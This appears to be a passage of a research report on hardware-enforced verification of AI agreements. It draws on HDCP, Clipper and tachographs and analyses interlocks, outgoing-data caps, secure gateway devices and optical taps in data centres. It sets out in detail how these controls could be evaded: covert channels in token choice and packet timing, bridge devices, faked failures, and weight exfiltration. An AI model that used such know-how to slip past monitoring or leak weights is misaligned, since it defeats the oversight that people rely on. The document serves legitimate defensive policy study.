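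In September 2010 someone anonymously posted a table of numbers online. Intel confirmed on 16 September, two days after the first reports, that it was the HDCP master key, according to Silicon UK's *Intel Admits Theft Of Copy Protection Protocol*. The company did not yet know how anyone had obtained it. The method from 2001 is a plausible explanation, because researchers later used ordinary equipment to recover the same key from 41 monitors without visibly damaging them.

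Felten explained in Princeton CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak* that the master key defeats both of HDCP's functions, encryption and device authentication. An eavesdropper who has the key and records a handshake can compute both devices' private numbers from their public vectors, and so decrypt the video. A manufacturer without a licence can use the master key to make device keys that every licensed device accepts.

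Intel replied that HDCP was still effective, because building a chip that used the master key would be very complex and expensive. Lomb and Güneysu, researchers at Bochum in Germany, tested this claim in *Decrypting HDCP-protected Video Streams Using Reconfigurable Hardware* (2011), using a commercial circuit board with an FPGA instead of a custom chip. They connected the board between a Blu-ray player and a screen, decrypted the video as it passed through and showed it on an unprotected screen. The materials cost about 200 euros, and the work was Lomb's degree thesis, according to Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *Checkmate! RUB researchers outsmart copy protection HDCP* (2011).

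The 200 euros do not include months of skilled labour, and the project depended on a master key that someone else had published. But a design needs to be developed only once, and Intel had counted on the cost of hardware as the remaining barrier. Güneysu thought the attack would hardly interest film pirates, who had simpler methods, and that it more seriously threatened government and military systems whose screens relied on HDCP for secrecy.

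In the same year, the hardware designer bunnie's *Implementation of MITM Attack on HDCP-Secured Links* (2011) demonstrated another inline device that used the master key on live high-definition video, for a purpose other than copying. In both cases, the attacker's inline device defeated encryption that manufacturers had built into the endpoints.

### Why revocation stopped working

Before the leak, DCP could respond to a stolen set of keys by revoking its selection vector, and every unlicensed device that contained those keys would stop receiving new films. After the leak, a manufacturer could give each device different keys, or a device could generate new ones whenever a player rejected the old ones. A selection vector has 20 ones and 20 zeros, so there are about 138 billion possible vectors. That is far too many to list, and some of them belong to televisions bought legitimately.

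Crosby and colleagues had also described a method that needs no new vectors. The unlicensed device waits for the player's vector and sends the same one back as its own. HDCP did not require the player to check for this. DCP could block the device only by revoking the player's own vector.

Digital signatures would have only partly fixed HDCP. If DCP had signed every vector it issued, and players had checked the signatures, attackers could not have invented new vectors. But they could still have calculated the private numbers for any signed vector they saw on a cable, then decrypted that connection or built a copy of the device. DCP would have had to find and revoke each copied vector.

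Even a revocation that works takes effect slowly, because players receive the revocation list only with new content. A player that shows only old discs may never receive it.

### Strippers and the lawsuits against them

An HDCP stripper is a box that sits between a player and a screen, completes the handshake as if it were an approved screen, and passes the video on without HDCP. Some buyers want to copy films, while others own a working older screen or projector that has no HDCP, or has a version that a new player won't work with. Felten wrote that HDCP's main practical effect had been to give electronics one more way of failing to work with a television. The same box serves both groups, so the manufacturer can truthfully advertise it for compatibility.

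When the master key appeared, Schneier's *Master HDCP Key Cracked* relayed a prediction that the main threat would come from makers of unlicensed hardware, because HDCP is hard to defeat with software alone. DCP and the studios therefore had companies they could sue under the DMCA, which prohibits selling devices whose main purpose is to get around copy protection.

On 31 December 2015, Digital Content Protection (DCP) and the film studio Warner Bros. sued LegendSky, a Chinese manufacturer. Their *Complaint for Damages and Injunctive Relief* (2015) lists 14 devices, one of which handled HDCP 2.2, the newest version at the time. The plaintiffs had tested three of the devices, including that one, and alleged that all three sent out protected video unencrypted. TorrentFreak's *Warner Bros and Intel Sued Over Defamatory 4K Piracy Claims* reports that LegendSky denied stripping HDCP and countersued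 for defamation and monopolisation. LegendSky argued that its device only converted the newer version of HDCP to an older one, and that the law allowed this.

The two sides settled in 2016, so no court ruled on this argument. According to TechRaptor, LegendSky withdrew its digital-to-analogue video converters but kept selling its device for the newest version of HDCP. Another seller, Ace Deal, agreed to pay $5.2 million and stop selling such devices, according to Engadget's *4K copy protection removal shop settles for $5.2 million* (2016).

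Converting the signal to an old version of HDCP is not much more secure than stripping the encryption. The master key for HDCP 1 has been public since 2010, so anyone with suitable equipment can decrypt the converted signal.

How much copying these devices caused is less clear. Engadget's *Intel, Warner sue over device that strips 4K copy protection* (2016) reports that copies of 4K streams from Amazon and Netflix appeared in November 2015, within weeks of the release of LegendSky's device. Nobody seems to have shown a direct connection, and at least one 4K copy that showed signs of coming from an HDMI cable had reportedly already circulated that August.

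### HDCP 2

HDCP 2, first released in 2008, is a new system that replaces the table of numbers with standard methods, using RSA to set up a key and AES to encrypt the video. An attacker who collects the private keys of 40 or more screens can no longer work out a master key from them. The player also measures how quickly the screen answers, to make sure it is nearby and not at the other end of an internet connection.

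Standard methods did not prevent mistakes in how the designers combined them. The cryptographer Green (2012), in *Reposted: A cryptanalysis of HDCP v2.1*, examined a version that had been out for about a year. To speed up later connections, a screen could return the key to the player in masked form, as key XOR mask, for the player to store. But the mask could be the same the next time. An attacker could record the masked key, start a new connection and present it to the screen as if it were a new key. The screen would mask it again:

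(key XOR mask) XOR mask = key,

which gave the attacker the original key. This is much the same error as using a nonce twice in AES-GCM.

In October 2012, DCP released HDCP 2.2, which fixed the flaw by having the screen contribute a random value. Because this did not help with devices already on the market, studios can mark a film so that players send it only to devices with version 2.2 or later. The mark protects the film but also leads people with older screens to look for a converter.

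No one seems to have publicly broken the cryptography in HDCP 2.2 or in 2.3, which followed in 2018. LegendSky's device suggests that this matters less than one might expect. Every receiver has to decrypt the video to display it, so a converter that contains a genuine receiver's keys can do the same without breaking the cipher.

DCP has also never withdrawn the broken version. Its *Licensing* page still offered licences for both HDCP 1 and HDCP 2 in July 2026, and its *Notice of HDCP 2.x Device Key Fee Increase* (December 2023) announced higher prices for both versions' keys. This is partly because the licence lets DCP change the specification only if products made before the change still work with products made after it.

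HDCP 1 may still be worth the money to DCP and the studios, even without secrecy. Large manufacturers still buy licences because they need access to films and could lose a lot in court, and the licence then determines what their products can do. Felten called HDCP "less a security system than a tool for shaping the consumer electronics market".

### Televisions and AI data centres

The linear key scheme was an avoidable mistake that designers of an interlock have no reason to repeat. The 18,000-gate RSA circuit that Crosby and colleagues mentioned would use less than a millionth of a Rubin chip's 336 billion transistors. A scheme that can be broken with keys from 40 devices also would not protect against an operator who owns 100,000. Each guarantee processor should have its own randomly generated key, so that extracting one reveals nothing about the others. Outside researchers who find a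 flaw in the published design should have legal protection.

The other problems do not depend on the mathematics. Manufacturers put HDCP's secrets into millions of devices and sold those devices to the people HDCP was meant to restrain. In a May 2001 note, Crosby listed possible repairs, the last of which was to give up, on the grounds that a designer has lost once someone can examine the hardware. That is too pessimistic for a good secure enclosure, but a state could spend far more than a student in Bochum on defeating an interlock.

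The verifier of an AI agreement would have better information than DCP. DCP does not know where its devices are, and its licence forbids manufacturers to use the keys to identify people or track products. A set of copied keys can therefore work in thousands of homes before anyone notices. The verifier could keep a register of every chip, and would become suspicious if the same key signed certificates in two places. Inspectors could also check the links in a few hundred data centres for unregistered boxes, whereas nobody can inspect every home with a television.

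Backward compatibility would also be easier to limit for AI chips, because accelerators have fewer owners than televisions, and those owners replace them more often. DCP's promise that old devices will always work with new ones would be a bad clause to copy, because a verifier must be able to reject flawed versions after a deadline.

Demand for ways to bypass the control depends partly on how much trouble the control causes honest users. If an interlock rejected legitimate network cards or stopped jobs for no good reason, even compliant operators would want a converter, and a dishonest operator could buy the same product and claim to have the same problem. The verifier could reduce this demand by approving new equipment quickly and supplying official adapters.

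A single unprotected copy of a film can supply everyone who wants it, and the same is true of a model's weights. A brief failure matters less for a limit on large training runs, because an operator would have to keep the interlocks defeated for weeks or months, which gives inspectors many more chances to notice.

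## What changes when the device must constrain its owner?

Apart from HDCP, the devices described so far mostly protect the people who own them. The owner of an encryptor or a firewall keeps it in a locked room, reports its faults and installs one on every path, because any gap would expose the owner's secrets. An AI operator who wants to escape a rule has no reason to do any of this. The operator also keeps the device in its own building, controls the surrounding wiring, and has plenty of time and spare units to practise on.

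### The five criteria with an unwilling owner

The first assumption to fail is that nothing bypasses the device. Evaluators of data diodes could assume this because the device's owner wanted the protection. An AI operator may want a bypass, and Petrie and Aarne list bridge devices that secretly join supposedly separate clusters among the attacks to expect. Encryption by the interlocks solves part of this problem, because chips without the keys cannot read the traffic on an extra cable. But the operator may also own accelerators that have no interlock. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), a companion report on treaties, therefore proposes a register of chips, data centres, chip factories and some of the machines that make chips.

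Physical protection fails just as badly when the attacker owns the device. A military encryptor sits on a guarded base, and a thief who gets in may have only one attempt at it. An owner controls the power supply and the temperature, and can ruin a hundred units while learning how to open the next one without damaging it. Petrie and Aarne expect that a state openly breaking a treaty might put thousands of experts to work on defeating the protection. Once those experts had a reliable method, they could apply it to chip after chip.

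Verification becomes harder because two parties now have to check the device. The verifier must check that the owner has not weakened it, while the owner must check for a hidden switch that would let a rival disable its chips. Nobody can prove a casing correct the way programmers can prove a parser correct. A state that helps to design the casing might leave it open to a particular kind of laser attack. The factory might also build something other than the published design, so Aarne and Petrie suggest testing a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000. If 1,000 devices were compromised, the testers would have a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one, and they would still have to recognise the flaw.

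Speed and availability change less, but the owner's complaints become hard to interpret. A company whose firewall is too slow buys a faster one, whereas an AI operator might overload an interlock on purpose and then ask for an exemption. Breakdowns might also be deliberate. If 100,000 interlocks failed as rarely as the Fort Fox diode, there would be about 1,100 genuine failures a year, enough to hide 100 cases of tampering. Aarne and Petrie propose that operators send failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction. The devices would also log when they were switched off, and the operator would have to explain each gap.

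### The Clipper chip

In 1993 the US government proposed an encryption chip, called Clipper, that was meant to keep telephone calls secret from everyone except officials with a lawful wiretap. Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, describes how it worked:

1. Two telephones agreed on a key for the call.
2. Each chip sent an access field, which contained its serial number and a copy of the call's key, encrypted with a key unique to that chip.
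3. The receiving chip checked the field and would not decrypt the call without a valid one.
4. Officials who had recorded the call used the serial number to request the chip's key from two agencies, each of which held half of it. They could then recover the call's key.

The weakness was in the third step. The receiving chip did not have the other chip's key, so it could not tell whether the field contained the call's key and could only test a short check value. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, showed that a user could produce a field that passed this test but was useless to the government. The encryption still worked, and the telephone at the other end needed no changes. Blaze found the weakness by sending ordinary commands to a sample card that the NSA had supplied, and did not have to open the tamper-resistant chip.

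NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*, from June 1994, conceded that users could nullify the access feature with enough time and trouble. It noted that Blaze's method could take 28 minutes, too long to set up a telephone call. It added that anyone who wanted to avoid a wiretap would more likely use a device without Clipper, or encrypt the call a second time with another device. This was probably true, but it is a poor defence of the system, because it means Clipper was not always invoked and users could avoid the constraint without breaking anything.

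AT&T was the only company to build a full product around the system, a telephone device that cost over $1,000. Blaze thinks the plan would have failed even if its check had been sound. The key database was an attractive target for thieves, software was making encryption almost free, and buyers were paying for a feature that served someone else.

An AI operator would have fewer alternatives than a caller had in 1994, since only a few companies make leading accelerators and a rule could cover nearly all new ones. But the operator could still encrypt data on the accelerator before the interlock encrypts it again. Clipper's faulty check also suggests that nobody should accept a guarantee processor's certificate just because it has the right form. The verifier needs some way to test whether the contents are true, for instance by recomputing a sample of the work.

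### Tachographs

A tachograph records how long a lorry driver drives and rests. European Union rules normally allow nine hours of driving a day, with a 45-minute break after at most four and a half hours. In a digital tachograph, a sensor on the gearbox measures the vehicle's movement and sends its readings over a cable to a recorder in the cab. Cryptography protects this link from the driver and the haulage company. Both may want longer hours, and both have access to the sensor, cable and recorder.

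National authorities checked 3.56 million vehicles at the roadside in 2021 and 2022 and found about 1.53 million offences, according to the European Commission's *Legal provisions of COM(2024)405* (2024). The Commission's companion document, *Social rules in road transport* (2024), attributes 6 per cent of these offences to tachograph manipulation or misuse, up from 4 per cent in the previous two years. That is about 92,000 offences, or one for every 39 vehicles checked, compared with one for every 76 before.

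These figures do not measure how common tampering is. The category also includes misuse, which need not involve touching the sensor or cable, and inspectors cannot count the tampering they miss. National shares vary widely. Manipulation and misuse made up 35 per cent of roadside offences in the Netherlands and 39 per cent in Malta, but Malta checked only 22 vehicles. At company premises, offences involving recording equipment, including faulty devices, rose from 26,926 to 192,810. More inspections may explain much of this increase. The Netherlands checked more than nine times as many drivers at companies as before, and more than half of the offences it found there involved recording equipment.

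The European Commission (2011) had earlier listed four reasons why tachographs were still vulnerable: seals that did not reliably show tampering, weaknesses in the encryption, misuse of driver cards, and fraudulent or negligent workshops. Better cryptography would fix only one of these. The workshop problem could recur in AI data centres, where the technicians who install and repair interlocks might work for the operator.

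New vehicles have needed a "smart" tachograph since June 2019. A second version, required since August 2023, also records border crossings and the vehicle's position during loading and unloading, which inspectors can compare with the driving record. Only 2 per cent of the vehicles in the roadside checks had a smart tachograph, so the figures are weak evidence of how well it resists tampering. Meanwhile, the number of officers trained to analyse digital tachographs fell from 20,058 to 17,081, and the number of devices they had for the task fell by more than a third.

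### Tamper evidence, tamper response and disablement

A tamper-evident enclosure probably needs no battery. Inspectors of nuclear materials already use seals and cameras to detect tampering. Petrie and Aarne note that attackers could apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but they think it would be difficult to do this for a large share of a data centre's chips without being noticed.

The sensors in a tamper-responsive enclosure need a battery, because otherwise the owner could switch off the power before opening it. One alternative is to derive the chip's secret key from the enclosure itself, for instance from small irregularities in a conductive mesh inside its walls. Cutting the mesh then destroys the key. This technique, called a physically unclonable function, needs no battery, but reading the key can take seconds, and some attacks require a response within milliseconds.

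A chip that has lost its key can no longer sign certificates, but it can still compute. The designers could encrypt the firmware the chip needs to run, so that losing the key would make the chip useless. But a single employee of the manufacturer could leak an unencrypted copy of the firmware, which the owner could then use on every chip.

A binding limit therefore requires a way to permanently disable the chip. Petrie and Aarne consider capacitors that destroy circuits with a voltage surge, antifuses (tiny one-way switches spread throughout the chip), and nanothermite, which burns intensely when ignited. Capacitors could be added to existing accelerators, whereas antifuses must be designed into the chip. Petrie and colleagues would keep the trigger separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could set it off remotely. Accidents would still be expensive. If one enclosure in 1,000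 went off by mistake each year, an operator with 100,000 chips would lose 100 of them annually.

Petrie and Aarne concede that a state could probably break even the best enclosures, although nobody had publicly broken any of the four devices they knew of with the highest FIPS 140 rating. The lack of public breaks is weak evidence that these devices would resist a state, because a state that broke one would have no reason to announce it. In 2025 researchers showed that cheap devices inserted on a server's memory bus can defeat some confidential-computing hardware, though its makers had not promised protection against such physical attacks.

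### Inspections and penalties

Hardware that a state can break may still be good enough if the state would have to break thousands of units and would probably be caught. Suppose an operator has 100,000 chips and inspectors examine 1,000 at random. The table shows the chance that they find at least one chip the operator has tampered with.

| Chips tampered with | If inspectors always recognise tampering | If they recognise it one time in ten |
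|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | more than 99.9% | 63% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | more than 99.9% |

An operator would have to tamper with many chips to carry out a large training run, so even mediocre inspectors would probably catch it. They would do little to prevent theft. Petrie and colleagues suggest that one state could run a rival's model on its own chips without being able to copy it, but breaching a single chip might be enough to steal that model. Forbidden ways of fine-tuning or running a model fall between these extremes, since they may need only a few chips.

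The calculation assumes that inspectors can choose any chip and that the operator cannot excuse missing chips as lost. Aarne and Petrie would supplement inspections with tamper-resistant cameras, checks on each chip's location and the work of intelligence agencies.

Secrecy is also hard to keep in a large organisation. Petrie and Aarne mention Volkswagen, where dozens of employees took part in cheating on emissions tests, and expect a company that cheats to involve only a few trusted people for fear of whistleblowers. A state could involve hundreds. Their example of a treaty that worked without perfect verification, the Biological Weapons Convention, is unconvincing because the convention has no routine inspections and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for years after joining.

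Penalties work only if the owner fears them. Czech inspectors can demand a deposit of up to 200,000 koruna (roughly 8,000 euros) from a haulier who might evade proceedings, according to trans.info, but no inspector has such power over a major state. Petrie and colleagues argue that hardware enforcement could help where deterrence fails, either because an actor such as a terrorist group is indifferent to punishment or because a state is strong enough to resist it. The argument is more convincing for the terrorist group, since a powerful state is also the owner most able to break the enclosure.

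### Owners who want a constraint

Some owners may adopt the device voluntarily because it makes their promises credible. NIST stressed that Clipper was voluntary too, but its buyers gained nothing from the access feature. A state that accepts interlocks, however, might persuade a rival to accept the same limit. Similarly, a road haulage company that obeys driving-time rules benefits if its competitors have to obey them as well. Italian authorities told the European Commission that the rules had helped to even out competition between hauliers.

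An owner with such a motive would guard the device and report its faults, as the owner of an encryptor does. But the motive can disappear, for instance if a company believes it is close to a decisive advance or a state expects a war. A promise made today would then bind the owner only if breaking it would disable the chips or bring a penalty that still outweighed the gain.

Outsiders also cannot tell a sincere owner from one who is pretending, so they would still need inspections. A sincere owner could make inspections easier by letting outsiders choose which chips to examine, or even letting them build the enclosures.

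## Where in an AI cluster do the precedents support an inline control?

The precedents best support an inline control at a data centre's outside connection, which carries relatively little traffic and can tolerate some delay. Between servers, network cards could control which accelerators exchange data, but could not easily determine what those accelerators compute. Inside a rack, separate devices are hardly practical at present, so a verifier would depend on the companies that make the chips.

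| Position | Closest precedent | Rule it could enforce | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside connection | The censor in an encryptor; the traffic normaliser | A cap on outgoing data, or a record of everything that enters and leaves | Work whose results stay inside |
| Network between servers | The key centre for military encryptors | Which accelerators may work together, and how much data groups may exchange | Traffic within a server or rack |
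| Links between accelerators in a rack | Encryption built into network chips | Which accelerators in the rack may exchange data | Work inside one accelerator |

### A cap on outgoing data

A chatbot service sends its customers text, which takes up far less space than the arrays of numbers that accelerators exchange. Cankaya estimates that 256 GPUs of the H100's generation can produce 385,000 tokens per second. In a common web format, each token travels in its own message of about 250 bytes, so the group sends

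385,000 × 250 bytes × 8 bits per byte ≈ 0.77 Gb/s.

For 200,000 GPUs this comes to about 600 Gb/s. To be safe, Cankaya priced equipment for 100 times as much traffic: about 150 FPGAs and 300 optical transceivers. These would cost 885,000 dollars, or just under 0.01 per cent of the price of a 9.3-billion-dollar data centre. The estimate excludes the physical security that would stop an operator from bypassing the equipment.

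The simplest rule at this position is a cap on outgoing data. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than that through its connections. Anthropic already lists limits on outgoing bandwidth among its protections for model weights.

The cap works only if the model is much larger than the output that has to leave. At 600 Gb/s, a terabyte of weights could leave in about 13 seconds. A large data centre serving customers at full capacity would need about 10 Gb/s even if the operator sent each token as a bare 4-byte number, and that is enough to carry a terabyte in 14 minutes. A cap alone therefore can't protect such a data centre, though it could protect an isolated research cluster whose staff need only short results. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests a compromise in which the most capable model sends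 only brief answers to a weaker model, which writes the full text for the customer.

### The Secure Gateway Device

A verifier could instead record the traffic and check it later. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Secure Gateway Device for this. It would sit just inside the point where the data centre removes the encryption that protects customers' traffic on the internet. The device relies on hashes, short fingerprints that anyone who has the data can recompute, but nobody can feasibly find different data with the same hash.

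An outgoing packet would go through these steps:

1. Before the packet arrives, the prover's and verifier's equipment jointly generate random numbers. Each side commits to a number that it can no longer change, both reveal their numbers, and the device combines them with XOR. If either side chose at random, the result is random.
2. The device overwrites header fields that the sender could otherwise choose freely. It uses the random numbers for fields that must be unpredictable, and zeros for padding.
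3. It holds the packet briefly and releases it on a fixed schedule, so that its timing carries less information.
4. A processor that the verifier trusts hashes the payload, usually together with the payloads of other packets, and sends only the hash to the verifier.
5. An optical splitter on that line gives the prover a copy of everything the verifier receives. The prover recomputes the hashes to check that they contain no secrets.

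Overwriting the headers closes channels like the one in an encryptor's priority field. For example, a computer that opens a connection can typically choose among 28,232 port numbers, and that choice can convey almost 15 bits. A fixed port number would also close this channel, but predictable values in some fields make it easier for attackers to hijack connections. The device therefore uses random values and keeps tables to translate the replies back.

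The prover stores the original data. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes, and the prover sends the matching data to a secure facility, which repeats the computation and checks that it gives the same output. The verifier sees only whether the check succeeded. If the checks succeed often enough, the verifier can be fairly confident that the declared work accounts for the traffic.

The most useful feature for rival states is that they don't have to agree on a chip both trust. The verifier's processor computes the hashes, while the prover's equipment controls when they leave, so the processor cannot signal through their timing. Each side watches the other's output through splitters, which have no software to compromise and, like a data diode, no path back to the line.

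Short messages would be a problem, however, because if each hash covered a single token, the verifier could hash every possible token in advance and look up the output in a table. Cankaya and colleagues recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message, or hashing about 100 packets together. Storage seems affordable. They calculate that with 100,000 GPUs, the prover would have to keep at most 1,260 petabytes a year, which would fit on hard drives costing about 22.5 million euros.

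### Could a terabyte still leak?

Cankaya's rough estimate is that about 100 bits per second could still leak through well-designed controls at the outside connection. At that rate, a terabyte of model weights would take

8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 100 bits per second = 8 × 10¹⁰ seconds,

or about 2,500 years. But the 100 bits per second is an untested estimate. Cankaya calls the figures behind it informed guesses at best, because no data were available on what an AI cluster's outside traffic typically contains.

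Cankaya and colleagues' own analysis of the Secure Gateway Device gives a far higher worst case. Small rounding differences can change a model's output, so a verifier who repeats a computation has to tolerate some mismatches. A dishonest prover could hide data in the choice among acceptable tokens. Based on results in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), they put this channel at 0.1 bits per token. For 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens per second, the leak would be

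200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second,

enough to carry a terabyte in less than three days. This assumes that the cluster runs at full capacity and that the prover controls all of its output, but it is still 400,000 times the rate in the 2,500-year example.

The other channels they examined are much smaller. By varying the number of packets in each 10-millisecond interval, the prover could send about 1,900 bits per second, but fixing the number of packets per connection would remove most of that capacity. The order of packets from different connections could carry much more, so the device would also have to fix that order. Faked hardware failures would carry only about 1,000 bits a day.

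Closing the main channel therefore depends on reproducing the output exactly. Cankaya and colleagues report that many systems can already do this bit for bit on the same hardware with the same settings, and that DeepSeek published software for it in April 2026. The prover would have to record those settings for every job.

Even 100 bits per second amounts to about a megabyte a day, roughly the text of a long novel. That is too little to steal a large model, but it could be plenty for exporting the results of secret research. The device controls only what enters and leaves, so it does not prevent such research. It also does not restrict hidden messages in incoming prompts, which could contain instructions for the research.

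All this assumes data has no other way out of the building. In laboratory tests, attackers have used radio emissions from a computer's memory to send about 1,000 bits per second over 3 metres and 100 over 7 metres. Cankaya thinks radio jamming could largely suppress such channels, but a verifier who wants a limit of 100 bits per second would have to account for them.

### Session keys and the network card

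The outside connection shows little about how many accelerators work together, so a rule about large training runs needs a control between servers. The network card is a natural place because all traffic between servers passes through it. In Petrie and Aarne's design, a modified card contains the interlock, and the accelerators form a group as follows:

1. The operator declares which accelerators will send data to which others.
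2. Each sender's guarantee processor asks an outside authority for permission to communicate with its intended recipients.
3. The authority returns a signed approval and the recipients' public keys. It can also limit the bandwidth or duration.
4. The sender's guarantee processor generates a random session key, encrypts it with each recipient's public key and sends it to them.
5. The recipients check the approval and load the session key, which lets them decrypt the sender's data.

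Like Black-Crypto-Red's key centre, the authority can limit the size of a group without learning what the group computes. Petrie and Aarne also describe a version in which each guarantee processor looks up the public keys in a local table. This version does not depend on an outside service, but no authority approves each group.

Accelerators often send the same data to many others, so each sender uses one session key for all its recipients. A thief who extracts the keys from one compromised card can therefore read everything that its partners send with those keys and forge messages in their names. Petrie and Aarne suggest that senders occasionally sign a hash of what they have sent, using a private key that the recipients do not have. This would expose forgeries but not stop the thief from reading the data.

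The card also cannot control traffic that stays on NVLink. In a rack of 72 connected GPUs, the smallest group it can isolate is the whole rack, so a limit of 1,000 accelerators would in practice be a limit of 13 racks.

### Fixed sets

A manufacturer could instead decide in advance which chips may work together. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses this "fixed set", crediting it to an earlier report by Kulp and others. Chips in a set communicate with each other at full speed but have only a slow connection to anything else. The paper also describes an adjustable cap on how many other chips each chip may communicate with. Only an authority such as a regulator can change the cap. If it counts only direct partners, it does not limit cluster size, because chips can pass data from neighbour to neighbour.

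A fixed set of chips needs no approval for each job, but an operator must still be able to replace broken chips, or the set shrinks with every failure. If replacement is easy, the operator can use it to add chips.

O'Gara and colleagues identify other weak points. An operator could divide a training run among several sets and tamper with one or two devices in each, which would carry the combined results between sets. Because the operator would not have to break into every chip, even expensive tampering might be worthwhile. Data could also travel over PCIe to the host processor and from there to another set. This would be slower, but researchers keep finding ways to train models over slower connections.

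How slow the connection between sets has to be depends on how far an operator can compress the data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that operators might give up on joint training if each exchange of gradients took 10 hours. (Gradients are the corrections that training calculates for each of a model's parameters.) For a trillion parameters at 16 bits each, this means a limit of

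16 × 10¹² bits ÷ 36,000 seconds ≈ 440 Mb/s.

If the operator could compress each correction to one bit, the exchange would take 38 minutes, and the limit would have to fall to about 28 Mb/s. According to preliminary work that the paper cites, compressing stolen weights to about one bit per parameter seems feasible, though a thief can retrain a model damaged by the compression.

Such a low limit could interfere with legitimate work. The 256 GPUs in Cankaya's example send 770 Mb/s when they serve customers in the usual format. If they sent only the 4-byte tokens, they would need about 12 Mb/s and could stay below the limit, but the operator would have to add the rest of the format outside the set.

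### Taps between servers

A verifier who wants to know what the accelerators are computing has to look at the data itself, but there is far too much to record. For the connections between groups of 256 GPUs, Cankaya proposes placing an optical splitter on every link. An optical switch would send the light from one randomly chosen link at a time to an FPGA. One group's links can carry about 205 terabits per second, so a 0.01 per cent sample is about 20 gigabits per second, which a single FPGA can handle.

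The sample could be convincing evidence, because the arrays of numbers that accelerators exchange are practically unique to a computation. The operator cannot predict which link the switch will select. If the operator labels each array with its job and position in the model, the verifier can repeat that part of the declared job and compare the result with the sample. But the tap, like an intrusion detection system, cannot block anything.

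The equipment for one group would cost about 25,000 dollars, or 0.2 per cent of the group's price of about 12 million dollars. Taps deeper in the network would cost up to 1.5 per cent of that price, because operators may first have to replace optical parts that are unsuitable for splitters. Both figures are paper estimates of material costs, and are at least 20 times the cost of monitoring the outside connection. Taps on the storage network could also record which models and datasets the servers load, for 0.3 to 0.5 per cent of the group's price.

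Splitters also weaken the signal by diverting light from the receiver. Cankaya expects a splitter that takes 10 per cent of the light to measurably increase link failures in a large data centre, because some links already have little light to spare.

Supply could be a bigger obstacle. In April 2026, the AI chips in use worldwide were equivalent to about 15 million H100s. A global agreement would need about 58,600 optical switches, at one for every 256 chips. Manufacturers made about 10,000 in 2023, and Cankaya cites a forecast that they will make more than 50,000 in 2029, mostly for other purposes.

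The taps also miss traffic inside each group. Google's groups can contain more than 9,000 accelerators, so a company might complete a frontier training run without sending anything past a tap.

### Copper cables inside the rack

Links within a rack are the hardest to tap. In NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks, NVLink runs over copper cables, and a simple splitter does not work on copper. At the speeds of the newest cables, the signal can lose more than 99.99 per cent of its power in transit, so a tap has to reconstruct the signal electronically before copying it.

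One way is to put a retimer in the cable, a chip that receives the weakened signal and sends out a clean copy. This would be a true bump in the wire, but current retimers add about 60 nanoseconds each, and Cankaya expects faster ones to add more. A message between two GPUs in such a rack crosses two cables, one to the switch and one from it. A retimer in each cable would delay the message by 120 nanoseconds and the answer to a request for data by 240. These are long delays on a link where a 640-byte message can arrive in 26 nanoseconds. Standard retimers also do not make the recovered data available to other equipment, so manufacturers would have to add a connection to provide it.

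The other way is to change the switch chip so that it copies a sample of the data passing through it. The copying would not delay the traffic, but only the switch's manufacturer could make the change. Cankaya expects either approach to take at least a year before production could begin.

Inspecting all of this traffic would be harder still. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* notes that the very large volume of internal traffic in training clusters makes inline inspection less useful. NVLink's built-in encryption can keep up with the traffic, but a verifier could use it to control which chips belong to a group only if NVIDIA added that function and the verifier trusted NVIDIA.

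The gap will matter more as racks grow. Cankaya thinks that one of NVIDIA's planned 576-GPU racks could train what counted as a frontier model in early 2026. Controls between racks would then miss the whole training run, and the verifier would have to rely on controls at the outside connection, records from the storage network or a guarantee processor inside the chip.

### Designs, demonstrations and requirements

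Most of these controls have been proposed but not built, and the most advanced ones protect an AI company from outsiders. The table gives each control's status according to the latest source cited here.

| Control | Status | Whom it would constrain |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing bandwidth | In use at Anthropic | Thieves |
| Paired encryptors between sites | Products on sale; a voluntary draft standard requires them | Eavesdroppers |
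| Secure Gateway Device | Design, with a software simulation at about 39 Mb/s (April 2026) | The operator |
| Taps between servers | Cost estimates; similar parts in use elsewhere (April 2026) | The operator |
| Network-card interlock | Design (April 2025) | The operator or thieves |
| Fixed set | Concept (2025) | The operator |
| Sensor for a chip's supply current | Measurements on an H200 (November 2026) | The operator |

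The simulation of the Secure Gateway Device ran at less than a thousandth of the speed of a 100 Gb/s link. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a few engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months, and they point out that other engineers have built the individual parts at full speed. The German stock exchange, for instance, uses dozens of FPGA taps to record trades with precise timestamps, but it controls its own network, so the taps do not have to withstand a hostile owner.

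The current sensor has been demonstrated, but it is not an inline device. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), a researcher used hardware from Amodo Design to record the current that an H200 drew. The sensor does not slow the chip's data links and avoids the problem of copper cables, but it cannot stop a forbidden computation.

The clearest call for inline hardware comes from *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), in which a non-profit group of security specialists sets out how an AI company could resist the most capable state attackers by 2028 or 2029. Every connection between two of the company's sites would need at least two inline encryptors in series, from different suppliers and with FIPS 140-3 Level 3 validation. The reasoning is the same as for the two layers of a CSfC link. Thiergart and colleagues add that NSA-certified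 Type 1 encryptors may be preferable if the government cooperates.

The same draft requires hardware that limits how fast data can leave the part of a cluster that holds the model weights. Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted drives. It also requires the accelerators themselves, rather than separate boxes, to encrypt the links between them. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether even several encryptors in series can protect a long-distance line against a state. If they cannot, training one model at several sites may be impractical.

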